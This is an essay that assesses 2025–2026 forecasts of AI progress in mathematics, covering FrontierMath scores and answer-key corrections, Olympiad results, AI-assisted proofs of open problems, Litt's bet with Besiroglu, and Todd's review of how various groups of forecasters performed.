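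Corrected answers account for some of the 2026 rise. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June, so the September score almost certainly comes from a different version of the problems than the end-of-2025 scores do. The table applies the earlier adjustment for faulty problems, with the same assumptions, to the later scores and to Todd's forecast.

| Share of old problems that rejected correct solutions | Released o3, April 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Best score, September 2026 |
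|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40.7% | 32% | 94% |
| 21% | 12.7% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| 42% | 17.2% | 70.2% | 55.2% | 94% |

Even in the last row, which is probably too generous, Todd's forecast was almost 40 points too low. But the real gain in 2026 is uncertain. It was 53 points if the errors had not lowered the earlier models' scores, and 24 if correct solutions had been rejected on every faulty problem.

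The errors also make it hard to tell whether progress sped up. Point gains are a poor measure of progress near the maximum score, so it is better to compare the odds of solving a problem. With no correction, those odds rose about sixfold between April and December 2025 and about 23-fold over the next nine months. With the full correction, they rose 11-fold and then about sevenfold. The apparent acceleration in the published scores could therefore be largely an artefact of the old answer key.

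A score of 94% on the corrected set leaves about 17 unsolved among the 285 problems that Epoch AI keeps private in the first three tiers. In the hardest tier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 19 of the original 50 problems as corrected or removed. Some problems may have seemed hardest for AI because they contained errors.

Cotra's forecast from January 2026 came much closer than Todd's. She used an Epoch AI index that combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 by the end of 2026. That corresponded to about 85% on the first three FrontierMath tiers, which she lowered to about 80% because progress tends to slow as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. She had five months more information than Todd, but she mostly extended a public trend. Her forecast also benefited from the correction to FrontierMath.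 If correct solutions were marked wrong on more than a fifth of the old problems, nobody could have scored 80% on the version in use when she made her forecast.

### The 2026 Olympiad

In the same January post, Cotra listed tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year. One was to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. The contest took place in Shanghai in July, and the following month Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that several AI systems had scored a perfect 42, which meant they had solved every problem. Her penalty for this forecast was 0.32 bits.

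These systems beat the gold cutoff of 29 by 13 points, whereas the 2025 systems only just reached theirs. The 2025 paper left open whether an AI could solve a typical hard problem in addition to the five easier ones. The 2026 scores show that the newer systems can, but not whether the 2025 systems could have.

Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025. AI missed that deadline but succeeded at the next contest. His penalty of 0.06 bits would have been the same if it had taken another twenty years, because the score for a yes-or-no question with a deadline doesn't depend on how long after the deadline the event happens.

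### What Wei and Litt said about research

Olympiad organizers choose problems that have known solutions and that a good student can finish in a few hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. A proof would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed.

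In July 2025 Alex Wei, whose model had just reached gold level, called the Millennium Prize problems "still very far away". Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not."

AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, fourteen months later. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models. The announcement, quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), also describes the proof as the product of "working with Claude". The proof is therefore a joint result, which isn't quite what Litt had asked about.

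Litt had argued that an Olympiad contestant has an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI systems would struggle with long contexts, long-term planning and consistency, and that their developers would lack clear rewards and training data for research. Wei thought models struggled with combinatorics because it often requires a leap of insight, which suggests another obstacle.

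Litt was right that research takes people months, but he wrongly inferred that an AI would also have to work coherently for months. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The Olympiad models of 2025 had also worked for hours. Much of the gain must therefore have come from improvements in what models could do within a few hours, so the long-range planning that Litt thought was missing mattered less than he expected.

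Litt gave his own explanation in August 2026, in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, but they weren't doing the excellent research he would have expected from a human with that knowledge, so he inferred that they lacked other abilities. He now thinks they acquired some of these abilities more easily than he had expected and never needed the rest, because their strengths make up for what they lack.

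Roman Sauer, reacting to the October results in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), says that OpenAI's model used a favourite technique of his in its solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique, borrowed from ergodic theory, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. A person would need to know Sauer's papers and the fields of both problems to see the connection, so a model trained on all of them has a much better chance.

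Litt qualified his statement by saying that some or all of the obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already, and he was describing what people could clearly foresee. Hardly anyone foresaw the proof. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a penalty of 3.8 bits. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the wave of results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

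The historical rate of resolution would have given an even lower number. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of those still open would be settled in the next century. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 0.9% chance of being settled within sixteen months.

Wei's remark is harder to defend, because he claimed that the prize problems were far away, and he knew more than almost anyone about the best mathematical model of the time. He could judge from his model's record what it could do that month, but evidently not what OpenAI's models could do fourteen months later.

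Outside mathematicians could misjudge what AI would achieve even a few weeks ahead. The October results included one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In the same collection of reactions, Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". A proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later.

### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt argued online with Besiroglu about whether AI would take decades to do high-quality mathematical research or get there much sooner. They bet on whether AI could produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt staked $750 that it could not, against Besiroglu's $250. At those odds Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he must have thought the chance was lower.

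Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms of a bet in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The AI had to produce a paper of that quality by March 2030, without detailed guidance on the mathematics and with no more than $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt would decide who had won by comparing the AI's work with papers published in 2025. Litt thought AI would quite probably help with such a paper by then, but doubted that it could write one alone.

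Litt changed his mind in stages. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave everyone a week to use AI to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from the group's own unpublished papers. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's system six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the results were better than he had expected. By February, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he expected to lose the bet.

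Litt conceded the five-year bet in early August 2026, less than eighteen months in. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had produced ten significant results. Litt said AI hadn't yet met the terms, but he expected it to very soon. The results OpenAI published in October typically cost no more than $1,000, about a hundredth of the budget the bet allowed.

He had also imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but in August he said this was definitely not true. The models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. The bet was therefore a sound test of whether AI could reach a high standard in some part of that work, but not of whether it could replace a mathematician.

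Traders on Manifold were closer to the truth than Litt, though they raised their estimate slowly. They gave Besiroglu a 56% chance of winning in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026. If the December traders thought success equally likely in each remaining year, their estimate implied a chance of about 18% for 2026. In January Cotra gave AI a similar chance, about 20%, of writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. In August she judged that AI had done this "in spirit". She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but several people told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. If the mathematics alone counts as success, her penalty is 2.3 bits.

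Cotra's forecasts, made on the same day, were good for the Olympiad but too low for research. The Olympiad problem was one step beyond a result AI had achieved six months earlier, while research had no comparable record to extrapolate from. She thought AI was reaching her milestones overall about 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and was furthest ahead in mathematics.

At least one low forecast proved right. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people forecast how many of the unsolved problems on Epoch AI's list AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. They gave about a 63% chance to one or none, 29% to two and 8% to more than two. The result was one or none. Results began to arrive in large numbers only weeks after this outcome had made it reasonable to conclude that the cautious forecasters were right about research.

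### Counting the open problems

By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. djbinder chose the 100 open problems that papers mention most often.

As a rough comparison, the half-life found by AI Impacts implies about 21 solutions per 100 open problems in 34 years, and about a third of a solution in six months. The first figure fits the count for 1992–2025, but the count for the six months in which AI was used is almost a hundred times the second. The two lists of problems differ, since AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia, but no plausible difference could explain a gap that large.

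Counting mentions avoids the need to judge which problems are important, and it prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing what AI has solved. But it favours problems in large fields and those on which many other results depend. It also gives a proof that opens up a field the same weight as one that settles an isolated question.

The figures don't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs because a single example is enough to disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October collection, at 78 of the 372 results (21%).

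The 372 problems in that collection came from about 4,000 given to the model, so OpenAI reported progress on about 9% of them. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions are roughly 6% of the problems attempted. That rate is very high for open problems, but a forecaster asked in advance about any one of them should still have said that the model would probably fail to solve it.

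After this many surprises, Litt stopped treating his own difficulty in imagining a result as evidence against it. In September, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) said that it was hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but that he expected it to. The trend has continued in the two months since.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

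Some of the evidence comes from LEAP, where different groups answered the same questions with numbers and dates. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in every group. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most people expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time. It passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July.

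These forecasts clearly tended to be too low, but the comparison probably exaggerates how common such errors were. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026. If AI passes the predicted level in April, the forecast is already wrong, whereas a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Anyone who checks in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may yet turn out too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been much.

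The benchmark questions are also not independent, since anyone who underestimated reasoning models would be wrong about all of them. Todd mostly compares central estimates with results, which shows who underestimated the pace of progress but not whether their stated uncertainty was reasonable. By his own count, the results fell within his ranges for three of his five LEAP forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

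His rule of thumb for company leaders allows a wide margin. A prediction that comes true in eighteen months instead of six is only a year late, but it took three times as long as predicted. A five-year forecast that missed by the same factor would take fifteen years. We also can't convert such statements into bits without knowing the probabilities behind them.

The leaders' record is also weak evidence that developers knew what particular models would do. Someone who expects fast progress everywhere will forecast well in a period of fast progress, even without seeing unreleased results. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress by the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, none of whom ran an AI company. Its record was much the same as the leaders'. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described, and he counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

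Wei was too pessimistic about research mathematics even though he had access to an unreleased model. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, when he accepted that the faster trend was real and began to think in ratios instead of percentage points. He could have made both changes months earlier, because the scores he needed were already public.
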